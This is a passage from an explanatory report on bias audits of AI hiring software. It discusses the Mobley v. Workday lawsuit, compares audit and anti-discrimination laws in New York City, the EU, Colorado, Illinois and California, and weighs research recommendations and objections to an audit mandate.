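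Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be. But she said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

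A general-purpose model falls between Lin's two examples. Like a spreadsheet, it is sold for any purpose, but it can recommend whom to reject, as Workday's software allegedly does. A vendor that builds a screener on the model looks much like Workday. The position of the model's developer is less certain, because the employer may have delegated nothing to the developer and may not know which model the product uses. The order doesn't address that arrangement.

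Lin rejected two other theories in 2024. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining claims were about disparate impact.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. In March 2026 she held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026), although two federal appeals courts have held otherwise. In June she allowed claims under California's discrimination law by people who live and applied for work outside the state. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

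The June ruling could also matter for audit laws. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under California law for what it does from its headquarters in the state, whether or not its customers are liable. Unlike New York City, California might have the jurisdiction to impose audit duties on the many AI companies based there. But the ruling concerned an existing discrimination law, and a court might treat a new mandate differently.

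None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. Lin had to assume the allegations were true when she decided whether the case could proceed. Workday denies them and says its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

The next major decision is whether the applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed a nationwide class and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer enables and configures them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

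Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most applications end in rejection or silence, and a comparison would need the rate of these outcomes in each group. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data obtained from Workday contained no ages. Both sides would have had much less to dispute if applicants' ages and the software's scores had been recorded together.

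### Laws in Europe and other American states

Few other laws make anyone hire an outside auditor to test hiring software for bias. The following table gives the position in early December 2026:

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Outside auditor for hiring bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Since July 2023 | Annual audit, publication and notice | Yes |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Originally from August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | No |
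| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Documentation, and risk testing for the most powerful models | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | From January 2027 | Human review of important automated decisions, among others | Apparently not |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Since January 2026 | No discriminatory use of AI in employment, and notice | No |
| California's employment rules | Since October 2025 | No discriminatory use, and four years of records | No |
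| California's privacy rules | From January 2027 | Notice, access and some rights to opt out | No |

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider must assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Cen and Alur describe these assessments as a mix of internal and third-party checks, but the Act lets providers of hiring software do the assessment themselves. An employer that uses a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, to screen candidates may itself become the provider and have to do the assessment.

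The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these hiring duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, which would help an auditor, but they don't have to test for bias in hiring.

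The EU does require independent audits under another law, the Digital Services Act. Very large online platforms need one every year, and Cen and Alur note that the same auditor can't do more than ten in a row. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, compared with $1,500 per violation in New York City.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The replacement is narrower, and *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Enforcement may start slowly. The state's attorney general has said he will concentrate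 on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law.

Illinois's AI employment law, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to ban discriminatory uses of AI but doesn't require an audit. A separate law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Those audits concern AI safety, so they wouldn't show an employer whether a résumé screener is fair, but the law shows that a state can require a model's developer to undergo an outside audit.

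### What the two research teams recommend

Gerchick and colleagues offer ten recommendations for future audit laws. Most respond to a problem they saw in New York's audits, but neither they nor Groves and colleagues tested whether the proposed remedies work:

| Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Create a central repository and a standard web address for audits | Evidence: the team spent hundreds of hours searching |
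| Keep old audits online | Evidence: new audits overwrote old ones |
| Use a standard, machine-readable format and give the tool's version | Evidence: the team had to extract and copy results from many formats |
| Cover more groups, including by age, disability and pregnancy | Judgement, drawing on existing discrimination law |
| Give auditors more access | Evidence that auditors lacked data; judgement that they need access to the system itself |
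| Analyse missing demographic data | Evidence: the missing data could change many results |
| Explain how auditors combined data, and use realistic cut-offs | Evidence: duplicate results and unclear pooling |
| Set guidelines for an auditor's overall verdict | Evidence of misleading claims; judgement that guidelines would help |
| Describe who is accountable for bias within the company | Judgement |
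| Require action on results, and enforce the law | Evidence that enforcement was absent; judgement about the remedy |

The third recommendation matters much more for general-purpose models, because an audit that doesn't identify the model's version can't show whether it covers the software now in use. The researchers suggest letting auditors run any test they like through the company's interface, without seeing the model's weights. Auditors could then look for the cause of a gap as well as measure it.

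The recommendation on verdicts is the most debatable. Readers would benefit from a plain conclusion, and financial auditors already have to give one. But if the metrics are poor, an official "pass" would make them look more reliable than they are. Gerchick and colleagues concede that many of their proposals would be hard to carry out, and that adopting all ten would probably still not make audits effective.

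Groves and colleagues' four broader recommendations call for laws that hold developers accountable, lead to action and put applicants first. Their evidence for this is fairly good. One auditor said that applicants' needs differ from those of the companies that pay for audits, and auditors described depending on vendors that had no duty to help. The view that binding vendors would solve that problem is a judgement.

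They also call for clear definitions and metrics. Interviewees complained about the law's scope, and the public comments show that both sides knew how much depended on the wording. Groves and colleagues go further, saying lawmakers should define terms in favour of the people a technology affects. That is a political judgement, but a reasonable one for a law meant to protect applicants.

Groves and colleagues also recommend standards and oversight for auditors, possibly with an ombudsman to hear complaints. Their interviews support this well, because auditors disagreed about what their job was. Finally, they recommend easier access to data and legal protection for auditors. The evidence for easier access is strong. Legal protection responds to the risk that an auditor who collects data without permission could break an American anti-hacking law. That worry seems to come from the wider field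 of algorithm auditing, since they report no New York auditor who faced such a threat.

### Objections to a mandate

Colorado's draft contains no audit mandate, as far as its critics describe it. In Crenshaw's comments on the draft, the Chamber of Commerce asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. It also objects that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. That objection is fair, and lawmakers considering an audit mandate should publish an estimate too.

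The cost depends heavily on how the mandate is designed. If a vendor had 500 customers and each paid $10,000 for an audit, the total would be $5 million a year, much of it for repeating the same work. If the vendor paid $200,000 for one thorough audit and each customer paid $1,000 for a check of its own prompt and cut-off, the total would be $700,000. These prices are invented, but the second design would be cheaper at most plausible prices.

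Small employers have a stronger objection, because an audit of their own hiring might reveal almost nothing. A company with 40 applicants a year has too few to calculate a reliable impact ratio for any group. A law could exempt companies with fewer than 15 employees, the threshold for the main federal law on employment discrimination. Slightly larger companies could rely on the vendor's audit as long as they used only prompts that the auditor had tested. The exemption shouldn't cover the vendor, because otherwise a biased screener sold only to small companies would never be tested.

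Vendors may object that audits expose trade secrets. This worry is reasonable if the auditor has to see the model's weights or the vendor's full instructions, but most of the tests described above need only black-box access, which involves neither. To prove later which instructions the auditor tested, the vendor could file a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The regulator could then check the version without publishing the text.

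False reassurance is harder to prevent. Companies have already described New York audits as proof that their tools are unbiased. Such claims would spread much further with a general-purpose model, because a developer could advertise one good result and hundreds of vendors could repeat it for products that give the model different instructions. The law could require anyone who cites an audit to state the model version, the prompt tested, the groups covered and the date. Few applicants would read all that, but regulators and competitors could use it to challenge a misleading claim.

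The most fundamental objection is that lawmakers should make companies pay for discrimination and let them decide how to prevent it. Liability doesn't depend on one metric, so a company can't satisfy the law by improving a ratio while its hiring stays unfair. Liability also avoids much of the argument over definitions. Illinois relies on this approach for employers, and Connecticut has strengthened it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

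Mobley's case shows how slowly liability can work. By the hearing in March 2027 it will have lasted four years, and the parties are still arguing about whether the software scored most of the people who joined the case. Claims Journal reports that experts think there have been few such lawsuits partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an applicant who complained to the city would face an impossible burden of proof.

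Audits could supply some of the missing evidence, but fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to avoid or hide them. As a compromise, a mandate could require companies to keep records but let them file detailed results confidentially with the regulator, while the public sees a shorter summary. A company that found a disparity and fixed it by the deadline could receive a lower fine, but applicants it had already rejected would keep their right to sue. Some companies would still prefer not to know about disparities, so the regulator would need the power to order audits.
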